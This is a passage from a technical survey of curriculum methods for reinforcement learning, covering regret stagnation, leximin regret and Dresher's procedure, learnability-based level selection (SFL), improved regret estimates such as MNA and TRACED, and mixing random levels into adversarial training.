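Beukman and colleagues released their code. JaxUED lists ReMiDi among the projects that use the library, but its own reference implementations cover only domain randomisation, PLR, robust PLR, ACCEL and PAIRED. Researchers who want to compare a new method with ReMiDi therefore have to use the original code or add ReMiDi to JaxUED themselves.

No independent replication of the ReMiDi experiments appears to have been published. Later work has cited regret stagnation more readily than it has adopted the algorithm. Monette and colleagues, including Beukman, give regret stagnation as one reason to look beyond regret when scoring levels, and they develop a different training method. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring levels by how much training on them changes the agent's network. Its main overview of existing methods covers PAIRED, several replay methods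 and a score based on measured improvement, but not ReMiDi.

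## Breaking the remaining ties: leximin regret and undominated policies

Under BLP, the agent can improve only on levels it can distinguish from those that earlier adversaries chose. If several minimax regret policies do equally well on the worst levels but differ on others that look the same, BLP keeps whichever one the first round reached. Beukman and colleagues mention a stricter rule, "leximinimax regret", as future work, which would break such ties by comparing the policies' second-worst regrets, then their third-worst, and so on. They do not develop the idea, but game theorists had long studied essentially the same rule and knew how to compute it for small games.

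### A tie that BLP does not break

This example follows from Beukman and colleagues' definitions, but it is not their own. The agent receives the same observation in each of three levels. It chooses action A, A′ or B, and the episode ends.

| | Reward, A | Reward, A′ | Reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Level 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Level 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Let a be the probability of A and b the probability of B. Regret is 2b on level 1, 2(1 − b) on level 2 and 0.5a on level 3. The first two add up to 2, so every minimax regret policy sets b = 1/2 and has a regret of 1 on both levels. It can split the other half of the probability between A and A′ in any way, because these actions give the same reward on levels 1 and 2.

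| Policy | Regret, level 1 | Regret, level 2 | Regret, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, half the time each | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A′ or B, half the time each | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The equilibrium adversary picks levels 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each and never picks level 3. If the first round ends with the agent mixing A and B, BLP fixes those probabilities after the only observation in the game, so later rounds can't change them. The agent then keeps a regret of 0.25 on level 3 that it could have avoided without increasing its regret on the other levels.

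The third T-maze differs because only a coin flip there protects the agent in the other two. BLP falls short only when several behaviours are equally good on the worst levels. Such ties arise easily in grid worlds, where going up and then right takes as many steps as going right and then up. The choice between these routes matters if, in some other level, one of them is blocked by a wall that the agent cannot yet see.

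### Weak dominance and leximin regret

One policy weakly dominates another if its regret is no higher on any level and lower on at least one. In the example, mixing A′ and B weakly dominates mixing A and B. A policy is undominated if no other policy weakly dominates it.

Leximin regret is more demanding. It sorts a policy's regrets from largest to smallest, r₁(π) ≥ r₂(π) ≥ … ≥ r_N(π), and ranks π above π′ if π has the smaller regret at the first position where their lists differ:

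rₖ(π) < rₖ(π′) for some k, and rⱼ(π) = rⱼ(π′) for every j < k

A leximin regret policy is one that no other policy ranks above. In the example, the sorted lists are (1, 1, 0.25) and (1, 1, 0), so mixing A′ and B ranks higher because its third entry is lower.

Every leximin regret policy is also a minimax regret policy, because the largest regret comes first in the sorted list of regrets. It is also undominated, because a policy with lower regret on one level and no higher regret on any other would have a sorted list that is lower at some position and no higher at the rest.

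An undominated policy can still be far from leximin. In the six-level game, raising p, the probability of choosing A after the first observation, reduces regret on level 2 but increases it on level 1. An undominated minimax regret policy can therefore choose p = 2/7 and have a regret of 1 on level 2. Leximin regret and BLP both require p = 7/8, which gives a regret of 0.175 on both levels. Neither BLP nor being undominated implies the other.

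Leximin regret also works in the noisy version of the six-level game, where BLP could leave a regret of 1 on the first four levels. It selects the policy that keeps this regret to 0.175, because it fixes only the worst regrets and lets the agent change the behaviour that produces them.

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, gave a more general argument for leximin by deriving the rule for ordinary outcomes from the following requirements. The rule must rank options consistently, reject weakly dominated ones, and ignore both the labels of the possible states and any states in which all options do equally well. It must also depend only on the order of outcomes, not on how far apart they are, and must not always choose as if the best outcome will happen. The requirement about order is the hardest to accept for regret, since the size of a shortfall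 usually matters.

### Exploiting an opponent's mistakes

Melvin Dresher described a procedure in 1961 for choosing among equally good strategies in a zero-sum game. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, illustrate the problem with a guessing game. Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses which. Bob can also just pretend to hide a penny, and then Alice wins nothing. Bob's optimal strategy is always to pretend, so every guessing strategy is optimal for Alice.

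But if Bob ever hides a penny, always guessing heads could win nothing, while guessing each side half the time wins half a penny on average. The pennies Bob never hides correspond to the ordinary mazes that the adversary never chooses.

Dresher's procedure prepares Alice for Bob's mistakes. With the agent in Alice's place and the adversary in Bob's, it works as follows:

1. Find all the policies with the lowest possible maximum regret, v₁.
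2. Set aside the levels on which every one of these policies has a regret of exactly v₁. No equilibrium adversary would choose any of the other levels, so choosing one would be a mistake.
3. Among the policies from step 1, keep those with the lowest maximum regret on the remaining levels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the policies left have the same regret on every level.

In the three-action example, step 1 keeps every policy with b = 1/2, step 2 sets aside levels 1 and 2, and step 3 keeps only the mix of A′ and B. BLP can miss this policy because it commits to a single policy after the first round, whereas Dresher's procedure keeps all policies that are still tied.

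The procedure selects exactly the leximin regret policies. Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen (1996), in *Protective Behavior in Games*, proved the general result for finite two-player zero-sum games in which players may randomise. They showed that Dresher's procedure selects the same strategies as leximin, which compares strategies by their lowest payoff, then by how many of the opponent's choices lead to it, then by the next lowest payoff, and so on. The result applies to environment design with finitely many levels and policies if the agent's payoff is its negative regret.

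All leximin regret policies have the same regret on every level, so any remaining ties between them don't matter. If two policies had the same sorted list of regrets but different regrets on particular levels, mixing them would produce a better list. For example, an equal mix of policies with regrets (1, 0) and (0, 1) has regrets (0.5, 0.5).

The game theorist Eric van Damme connected Dresher's procedure to proper equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium that Roger Myerson introduced in 1978. Myerson assumed that players occasionally make mistakes, but are far less likely to make a mistake that loses them more payoff than one that loses them less. A proper equilibrium is the limit of such play as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero. Van Damme showed that applying Dresher's procedure to both players gives a proper equilibrium, and in zero-sum games every proper equilibrium has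 this form. A leximin regret policy is thus a best response to an adversary that samples every level, some of them extremely rarely. Against such an adversary, A′ always has lower expected regret than A, because level 3 has some chance of appearing.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires play to be optimal under some belief, but this does not guarantee sensible behaviour of this kind. In another of Miltersen and Sørensen's games, Bob always hides a penny and may then give Alice a second one as a gift before she guesses which side is up. An optimal Bob never gives the gift, and a standard algorithm produced an equilibrium in which Alice always guesses heads if he does. This is a best response if she believes that Bob hid the penny heads up, but if he hid it tails up she gets only the gift. Dresher's procedure has her guess each side half the time, which guarantees an average of one and a half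 pennies. BLP would do the same, because Alice can tell from the gift that she is in a situation an optimal Bob never creates.

### The cost of a complete ranking

For a small finite game, a computer can find a leximin regret policy by linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Describe a policy by the probability it gives to each deterministic policy, so that its regret on a level is a weighted average of theirs. If vᵢ is the lowest maximum regret found in round i, round t solves this problem:

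minimise z, subject to

Regret(π, θ) ≤ vᵢ for every level θ set aside in an earlier round i

Regret(π, θ) ≤ z for every remaining level θ

The solution gives vₜ. A second linear program finds the levels on which regret can be lower than vₜ without breaking any constraint, and these go on to the next round. Dresher's original version listed every corner of the set of optimal strategies, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. Miltersen and Sørensen avoid listing them by carrying the constraints forward. With N levels, their method needs at most 2N linear programs, each about the size of the one that finds an ordinary equilibrium.

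The number of deterministic policies is a further obstacle. An agent with two actions in each of 20 distinguishable situations has more than a million. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, solved this problem for zero-sum games by working directly with the game tree, in time polynomial in its size. For two-player game trees that need not be zero-sum, *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form* (2026) proves that finding a proper equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and no efficient algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems. Even the fast method for zero-sum games has to represent the whole tree, which is infeasible for mazes with more than 10²⁹ possible arrangements of walls.

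Deep reinforcement learning would have to replace these exact calculations with estimates, and no standard method ranks policies by comparing thousands of noisy regret estimates one position at a time. Lower positions in the list count only when all the higher ones tie, and sampled estimates almost never tie. An agent that flips a coin in a T-maze gets a return of 1 or −1, so an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 episodes per level, or 40 million for a buffer of 4,000 such levels.

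A tiny difference in worst-case regret can decide between policies that differ much more on other levels. Suppose A′ received 0.999 on level 1 instead of 1. Any mix of A′ and B would then have a maximum regret of at least 1.00025, while mixing A and B would still give 1. Leximin regret, like plain minimax regret and BLP, would select the mix of A and B, which lowers the maximum regret by 0.00025 but has a regret of 0.25 on level 3. A designer could prevent this by letting regret on the levels set aside exceed vᵢ by a small tolerance. A tolerance of 0.001 would allow the mix of A′ and B again and weaken the worst-case guarantee by no more than 0.001.

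The agent could avoid sorting by minimising a smooth objective, the sum of e^(β × regret) over all N levels. With a large enough β, this objective ranks any two policies as leximin regret does. If the first difference between their sorted regret lists is d, any β above ln(N)/d is enough. For 4,000 levels and a difference of 0.01, that bound is about 830. With β at that value, a level with a regret of 0.9 would have about 10⁻³⁶ times as much influence on training as a level with a regret of 1. If the worst levels were T-mazes, the agent would learn almost nothing from ordinary mazes, so stagnation would return in practice. The entropy bonus described earlier has the same trade-off, since it corresponds to this objective with β = 1/α.

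### Settling for an undominated policy

Removing weakly dominated policies takes less computation than ranking all policies. Iancu and Trichakis (2014) studied the same problem in robust optimisation, which chooses the decision with the best worst-case result when some data are uncertain. They showed that the standard approach to linear problems can return a decision that another one weakly dominates. They proposed Pareto robust optimisation, which accepts only undominated decisions among those with the best worst case. Finding such a decision is about as hard as solving the original problem. In tests on investment portfolios, inventories and project schedules, these decisions brought significant gains without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

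The idea carries over to the regret game. Starting from any minimax regret policy π₀, one more linear program is enough:

minimise the sum of Regret(π, θ) over all levels, subject to Regret(π, θ) ≤ Regret(π₀, θ) for every θ

The solution is undominated, because a policy that dominated it would meet the same constraints and have a smaller sum. In the three-action example, this step replaces A with A′. In the six-level game, it cannot move an agent away from p = 2/7, since raising p would increase regret on level 1. Applying the step to a BLP policy instead of an arbitrary minimax regret policy would keep the 0.175 that BLP guarantees there and remove any weak dominance. A neural network could only approximate the constraints, but it would not have to sort the regrets.

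### Whether the list of levels matters

A well-known weakness of leximin is that it counts how many states give each outcome, so listing a state twice can change the ranking. Suppose the agent must always turn the same way in T-mazes L and R. Turning left and turning right both have sorted regrets of (2, 0), so they tie. If the designer lists L twice, the regrets become (2, 0, 0) for left and (2, 2, 0) for right, so left ranks higher even though the task is the same. The list can be quite arbitrary in environment design. The ReMiDi experiments, for example, used many T-mazes that differed only in their boundaries.

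Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that every plausible rule has this weakness. His proof uses three options whose payoffs in three states are (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1). If splitting a state makes no difference, the first two options are equally good, because they come from (2, 1) and (1, 2) by splitting the second state. The last two are also equally good, because swapping two states turns one into the other. By transitivity, the first and third are equally good, but the third weakly dominates the first. A rule that is unaffected by duplicate states must therefore violate the ban on weakly dominated options or another basic requirement, such as transitivity.

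There is a stronger reply in environment design, because agents can randomise. Flipping a coin in the T-mazes gives a regret of 1 on every copy of L and R, which beats always turning the same way, however often the designer lists each maze. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues prove the general result that, when players may randomise, leximin selects the same strategies as the protective criterion, which Barberà and Jackson (1988) had compared with leximin in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*. The protective criterion compares the sets of states that give the worst outcomes, without counting their members. Copies of a level always have the same regret, so adding one cannot change these comparisons. In the linear programs, a copy only repeats an existing constraint.

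This reply holds only for the best policy. The number of copies can still affect how leximin ranks the imperfect policies that an agent passes through in training, and it has its full effect if the designer deploys a deterministic policy. It also biases the smooth objective. With β = 10 and L listed twice, an agent minimising the sum of exponentials turns left 51.7% of the time instead of 50%. A larger β reduces this bias but also leaves less training for the levels with lower regret.

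## Choosing levels by how much the agent can still learn

BLP and leximin regret still score levels by regret but change how the game uses those scores. A more direct response to stagnation is to stop choosing training levels by regret, since some regret may be irreducible. *No Regrets*, by Alex Rutherford, Michael Beukman and colleagues, proposes training on levels that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

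### Learnability

If an agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is

p(1 − p)

This score is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. A level the agent solves one time in ten scores 0.09. The formula comes from earlier work by Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues on choosing tasks from a fixed pool.

Rutherford and colleagues give three reasons for using learnability, p(1 − p). First, in a task that rewards only reaching the goal, p is how often the agent has a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how far its success rate could still rise, so their product is a rough measure of expected improvement. Second, Tzannetos and colleagues proved, for two simple learning settings, that choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step. Third, p(1 − p) is the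 variance of an outcome that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent's results are.

An agent with a single adjustable number x shows how the formula relates to learning. Suppose it solves a level with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Then

dp/dx = p(1 − p)

A small change in x raises the success rate most when p is 1/2 and hardly at all when p is near 0 or 1. This calculation leaves out how the same change affects the agent's success on other levels.

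### The algorithm

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) alternates between scoring levels and training on them:

1. Generate N random levels.
2. Run the current agent on each level for L steps without updating its policy, and record its success rate p.
3. Fill a buffer with the K levels that have the highest p(1 − p), replacing the previous contents.
4. Train the agent for T updates. For each update, draw a share ρ of the training levels from the buffer and generate the rest at random.
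5. Return to step 1.

The default settings are N = 5,000, L = 2,000, K = 1,000, T = 50 and ρ = 0.5, with 256 levels per update. For robot navigation, Rutherford and colleagues used a buffer of only 100 levels and set ρ to 1, so the agent trained only on selected levels.

Measuring p takes repeated attempts at each level. In the robot task, one scoring round uses 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million simulator steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. The scoring steps are fast on a graphics processor because they run in parallel and require no learning calculations. In mazes, scoring 25,000 levels took 2.2 seconds and the next 100 updates took 35 seconds. A full SFL training run with one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation and 84 for robust PLR. With four robots, SFL took about 25 hours and ACCEL about 18. With a slow simulator, the extra steps would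 take up a much larger share of the training time.

### What the usual regret estimates measure

Rutherford and colleagues developed SFL after examining how existing methods choose levels. They used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot with a laser range sensor must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They took an agent trained by PLR with MaxMC scores, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten bands of success rate, and compared the scores with the agent's results.

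On a solvable level where the agent is rewarded only for success, regret is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so a good estimate of regret should fall as p rises. MaxMC instead rose slightly with the success rate and did not correlate with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that it gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's value predictions are the cause, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its return accurately.

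The same problem appeared in the levels that each method stored. These figures are averages over training:

| Levels | Learnability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| All random levels that SFL scored | 0.01 | 69% |
| SFL buffer | 0.22 | 59% |

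The regret-based buffers were hardly more learnable than random levels, and the agent could already solve most of what they contained.

### Performance on the worst levels

Researchers usually test these agents on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues add a test of robustness. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select the α% on which it does worst. They then run it again on those levels and report its success rate. The second run is necessary because the agent does badly on some levels in the first run only by chance.

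With one robot, all methods had similar success rates over all levels, but SFL did better than domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL on the worst levels for a wide range of α. With four robots, it beat them on both random and hand-designed maps. In ordinary grid mazes, most methods tied on the hand-designed tests, but SFL was significantly better on the worst levels. It also beat PLR and domain randomisation in XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid-world tasks with varying rules, given the same computing time. When the tests allowed only half the usual number of obstacles, SFL kept its advantage in JaxNav but lost it in mazes.

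The score accounts for much of this improvement. PLR and ACCEL performed better with learnability than with MaxMC, and SFL performed worse when positive value loss replaced learnability. A score that gave the same value to every level the agent solved only some of the time did worse than p(1 − p), but still beat every regret-based method in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the gain therefore comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves. Other researchers have since adopted the learnability score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, uses it to select training environments.

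### The exact-regret oracle

One method matched SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed maps in single-robot JaxNav. It followed the SFL procedure but scored each level by 1 − p and sampled only solvable levels. On solvable levels, this score is close to exact regret.

This result counts against the view that regret is the wrong score for choosing levels. Rutherford and colleagues also conclude that the theory is sound and that the problem lies in the common approximations. The 1 − p score performed badly when it could choose from all levels because it favoured unsolvable ones, which have no regret. The score failed there because it does not approximate regret on unsolvable levels. The oracle's advantage comes from information about which levels are solvable. A path search can provide this in a simple map, but few complex tasks have an equivalent. Learnability does not need this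 information because it gives unsolvable levels a score of zero.

The oracle result provides little evidence about stagnation, however. A JaxNav robot observes the direction of its goal, and the experiment included no levels designed to look alike but require opposite actions. Most of the regret was therefore probably reducible, unlike in the ReMiDi experiments, where exact regret caused stagnation. Together, the experiments suggest that exact regret is a good score only when the agent can eliminate most of it.

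Even without irreducible regret, the best success rate to train at may depend on the task. Rutherford and colleagues tried a score that was zero for levels the agent never solved and otherwise rose as the success rate p fell, which makes it similar to regret. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but struggled in XLand-Minigrid. A score that rose with p had nearly the opposite results.

### A better estimate of regret

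If poor estimates are the problem, a better estimate might help as much as a new score. Mead and colleagues propose maximised negative advantage (MNA). They argue that positive value loss measures the wrong kind of surprise, since an agent on a difficult level usually does worse than it predicted. MNA measures how far the agent falls below the best prospects it had at any point in the level.

Take any step t of an episode. For each later step t + k, let Bₖ be the reward collected since t plus the agent's prediction of what it will still get:

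Bₖ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)

The shortfall after n steps is

max(B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ) − Bₙ

MNA averages this shortfall over different values of n, giving less weight to longer stretches, and then over the steps of the episode. Suppose an agent predicts a return of 0.4 at the start, 0.8 after finding a key and 0.1 after losing its way. With no discounting and no reward so far, its shortfall from the start is 0.7, the difference between 0.8 and 0.1. If the environment is deterministic and the predictions are correct, the agent could have achieved 0.8 by repeating its moves up to finding the key and then following its usual policy, so the best attainable return is at least 0.8.

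Predictions are often wrong, and an agent that is too optimistic about an impossible level would give it a high score. Mead and colleagues prevent this by setting the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved. The rule also excludes solvable levels that the agent has not solved yet.

Their experiments covered ordinary mazes, mazes whose test versions require a key to open a door, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes into storage spaces. DEGen is their piece-by-piece level generator. The table gives average success rates on hand-designed tests over eight runs:

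| Method | Mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

MNA helped most in the key mazes, where few random levels require the key. Mead and colleagues suggest that SFL did less well there because learnability depends only on how an episode ends.

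The methods ranked differently in Sokoban, where MNA did no better than MaxMC in PLR and much worse in ACCEL. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and Mead and colleagues suspect that many of the solvable ones are already difficult, so a score that favors difficult levels helps less. They do not explain why SFL failed almost completely. It may have failed because it regularly empties its buffer and has to find rare solvable levels again, whereas PLR can keep them for a long time.

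MNA uses data from ordinary episodes, so it avoids SFL's repeated attempts at each level. For the same number of policy updates in mazes, SFL took 10.9 hours, PLR 6.9 and ACCEL 5.7. DEGen took 25.8 hours because it also has to train the level generator. The extra time brought a greater benefit in larger mazes. On 21-by-21 training levels with keys, DEGen reached 80%, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, when all three used MNA.

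### Adding prediction errors and transfer

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) also keeps regret as the target. It estimates a level's difficulty by adding a second term to positive value loss. This term measures how badly a separate network predicts the agent's next observation, and is meant to capture what an agent in unfamiliar surroundings still has to learn that its value errors miss. Each level also gets a "co-learnability" score, which is how much the estimated difficulty of the levels replayed next falls, on average, after the agent trains on that level. TRACED ranks levels by a weighted sum of difficulty and co-learnability, and otherwise works like ACCEL.

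On 12 test mazes, TRACED agents succeeded 66% of the time after 10,000 updates. ACCEL reached 54% after 10,000 updates and 60% after 20,000. Robust PLR reached 65% after 20,000, so TRACED's advantage over it was mainly faster learning. TRACED used the same number of simulator steps as ACCEL and took 6% longer to run. In a comparison with four JaxNav robots, TRACED performed about as well as SFL without SFL's repeated attempts. That comparison used three random seeds and a fifth of the original training length.

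Most of the improvement came from the prediction-error term. In an ablation test, the full method scored 70%. The score fell to 65% without co-learnability and to 40% without the prediction-error term, which is below ACCEL's 49%.

The theoretical argument for the prediction term is weaker than these results. Cho and colleagues prove that the prediction error is an upper limit on one part of the regret that positive value loss misses. They conclude that adding it to positive value loss, with the right weight, reduces the regret estimate's worst-case error. This does not follow, because the missing part can be far below that limit, and the added term then makes the estimate too high.

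Evidence from a different kind of task is mixed. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five simulated four-legged robots with robust PLR, using either positive value loss or learnability as the score. On random terrain, learnability did slightly worse for four robots and better for one. On structured terrain unseen in training, such as stairs and trenches, it had the higher average for all five, by 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points. Switching from positive value loss to learnability in a version of ACCEL helped some robots and hurt others. No method led on every robot and every type of terrain. A simple rule from robotics, which moves to harder terrain once the robot succeeds at least half the time, ranked among the best most often.

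### T-mazes, levers and unsolved mazes

None of these tests used levels designed to cause stagnation, but the formulas show how the scores would behave on the examples from Beukman and colleagues. The table assumes that the agent predicts its average return correctly and has succeeded at least once wherever its success rate is above zero. The table's MaxMC scores use the agent's prediction at the start of the episode.

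| Level and current behaviour | Can training reduce the regret? | Regret | Learnability | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, flips a coin | No | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Hidden lever, guesses | No | 19.7 | 0.015 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary maze, never solved | Yes | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary maze, solved half the time | Yes | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary maze, solved 90% of the time | Yes | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

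Learnability would prevent stagnation in the lever game. An agent that guesses among 64 hidden levers succeeds once in 64 tries, so the level scores 1/64 × 63/64, or about 0.015. A level with a visible answer starts with the same score, because an untrained agent ignores the answer and guesses. Training would therefore include both kinds at first. Once the agent began to use the answer, the visible-answer levels would score higher until it succeeded more than 63 times in 64. Exact regret would always favour the hidden-answer levels.

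T-mazes are the opposite case. The agent succeeds on them half the time, so they have the maximum learnability even though it can learn nothing more from them. An ordinary maze can at best match their score. If half of 5,000 random levels were T-mazes, they would fill almost all of the 1,000 places in SFL's buffer. With ρ = 0.5, about a quarter of the agent's training would still be on ordinary mazes, but only because SFL mixes in random levels. With ρ = 1, almost none of it would be.

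The one-number agent shows why the score fails here. If it turns left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), it succeeds with probability p in T-maze L and 1 − p in T-maze R. Any change in x that raises its success rate in one maze lowers it by the same amount in the other. Each maze seems learnable by itself, and a score computed on one level at a time cannot detect this conflict.

Whether learnability resolves stagnation therefore depends on how likely a guess is to succeed. If an agent guesses among k equally likely options, the level's score is (1/k)(1 − 1/k), which is 0.25 for two options, about 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten. Scoring by learnability thus gives little weight to levels with many options but still strongly favours levels with two.

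The newer estimates of regret have the same weakness. In a T-maze, MNA is zero after a correct guess and close to 1 after a wrong one, so it averages about 0.5. An ordinary maze the agent has never solved scores zero. Positive value loss also averages 0.5 in a T-maze. TRACED could give an unsolved maze a positive score if the agent has trouble predicting its surroundings, but it could do the same for an impossible maze. Its co-learnability term is better suited to the problem, because training on L makes the agent worse in R and so should not reduce difficulty overall. But TRACED adds this term to the difficulty estimate, so a T-maze could still rank highly on difficulty alone.

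### What learnability gives up

SFL has no guarantee like that of minimax regret, partly because it does not select levels on which the agent always fails. For example, mazes with the cheese away from the corner have a learnability of zero for a mouse that only ever reaches the corner. An exact-regret adversary would choose these mazes, but SFL would include them only among its random levels until the mouse happened to reach the cheese. MaxMC and MNA, the usual substitutes for regret, also give these mazes a score of zero, so they offer no more protection here than learnability does.

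Choosing levels by learnability also doesn't keep the agent turning left and right with equal probability in T-mazes. If it turns left 90% of the time, its success rate is 0.9 in L and 0.1 in R, and both mazes have a learnability of 0.09. SFL would choose them equally often, so, as with domain randomisation, nothing would push the agent back towards equal probabilities. Random drift could leave it always turning left. Both T-mazes would then have zero learnability and drop out of the buffer, which would end the stagnation but raise the agent's largest regret from 1 to 2.

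The formula also requires every episode to end in success or failure. An agent that always reaches the goal by a slow route has a success rate of 1, so learnability is zero even if a faster route would earn more. The score does not depend on the size of the rewards either, so multiplying all the rewards in the lever game by ten would leave it unchanged. For tasks with a range of outcomes, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the agent's returns, and Monette and colleagues later developed this idea.

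Rutherford and colleagues tested only deterministic environments. In a stochastic environment, SFL could also keep choosing a level indefinitely when the agent can't improve on it. For example, if the outcome depends only on a fair coin toss made anew each episode, the level has zero regret but a learnability of 0.25.

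## Keeping every level in training, or weighting levels by expected use

SFL keeps some ordinary mazes in training by mixing random levels in with those it selects. A regret-based method could do the same by letting the adversary choose most levels and drawing the rest from a fixed distribution P, so that levels covered by P never drop out of training. A designer who knows which levels the agent is likely to meet can also give those levels more weight in P.

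### The effect of a fixed share

Suppose a share r of training levels comes from P and the adversary chooses the rest. The following derivation is an inference from the definition of the regret game, not a published result. The agent maximises its average return over all training levels, which is the same as minimising its average regret. The adversary controls only its own share, where it still does best by choosing the levels with the highest regret. At equilibrium, the policy therefore minimises

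(1 − r) × largest regret + r × average regret under P

Setting r to 0 gives plain minimax regret, and setting it to 1 gives domain randomisation. In a game with finitely many levels and deterministic policies, a small enough r only breaks ties between minimax regret policies. Moving away from these policies raises the largest regret at no less than some fixed rate, while the rate at which average regret can fall is bounded. Below a certain r, the rise therefore always outweighs the fall in the combined objective, and the agent ends up with whichever minimax regret policy has the lowest average regret under P. If P covers every level, this policy is also undominated, since a policy that dominated it would have a lower average.

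In the T-maze game, any r below 1/2 is small enough. If the agent turns left with probability 1/2 + δ, its largest regret rises by 2δ, and its average regret under P falls by at most 2δ, even if P contains only mazes with the goal on the left. The agent therefore keeps turning left or right with equal probability. It also learns the ordinary mazes, because solving them lowers its average regret without raising its regret elsewhere.

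The six-level game shows how this differs from BLP. The table covers the two levels that share the first observation, with r small:

| Rule | Chance of action A | Regret, level 1 | Regret, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLP | 7/8 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Mixing, P uniform | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mixing, level 1 over seven times as likely as level 2 | 2/7 | 0.057 | 1 |

With a uniform P, the agent accepts slightly more regret on level 1 to eliminate regret on level 2. If P is weighted heavily towards level 1, the agent lets regret on level 2 rise to 1, the most that minimax regret allows. Mixing handles noisy observations better than BLP does. In the noisy version of the game, mixing with a uniform P limits regret on the first four levels to about 0.197, whereas BLP could leave it at 1.

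### What the share costs

A larger r can weaken the worst-case guarantee. Comparing the equilibrium policy with a minimax regret policy gives the limit

largest regret ≤ v + (r / (1 − r)) × (v − Irr(P))

where Irr(P) is the irreducible regret under P. If one policy can be optimal on every level, v is zero and mixing costs nothing at equilibrium. With r = 0.1 in the T-maze game, the largest regret cannot exceed about 1.11, and by the calculation above it stays at exactly 1.

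Jiang and colleagues, who introduced robust PLR, used their bound to argue for removing random levels from training. They warn that these levels can draw the agent towards policies that do well on unstructured levels but are less robust. They also prove that, for any share of random levels, some environment comes within a constant factor of their bound, so no single share is harmless in every game.

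Robust PLR thus removes a safeguard against stagnation. In the T-maze experiment of Beukman and colleagues, one batch in five consisted of new random levels, half of them ordinary mazes. The original PLR would have trained on these batches, so about a tenth of its training would have been on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues did not include the original PLR in their comparison.

Evidence from other tasks is divided. Robust PLR beat the original PLR in mazes and car racing, but Monette and colleagues report that methods that select levels by score tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unfiltered random levels. A fixed share of random levels may also make training steadier. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that an adaptive curriculum keeps changing the mix of levels while the agent's own learning changes what it experiences in each level.

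### A minimum probability for each level

Monette and colleagues build similar protection into the adversary. Their method, NCC (NonConvex-Concave optimisation), gives each of N levels a probability yᵢ, and the adversary maximises

Σ yᵢ × scoreᵢ + α × H(y)

where H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ is the entropy of its distribution. The agent minimises the same quantity. The entropy term gives the agent several different levels to train on at each step. It also gives the adversary a single best distribution for each policy, one that shifts gradually as the policy changes. Without it, a tiny change in scores could make the adversary switch entirely from one level to another.

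Each iteration of NCC has four steps:

1. Sample training levels according to the current probabilities.
2. Score the agent on all N levels.
3. Update the policy on the sampled levels.
4. Raise the probabilities of high-scoring levels, adjust for entropy, and project the result back onto the allowed distributions.

The theory requires every level to have a probability of at least ξ. This has the same effect as mixing, because reserving ξ for each of N levels means drawing a share Nξ of training uniformly and leaving the rest to the adversary. With 4,000 levels and ξ = 1/100,000, the uniform share is 4%. Monette and colleagues need the minimum for a different reason. The slope of the entropy term grows without limit as a probability approaches zero.

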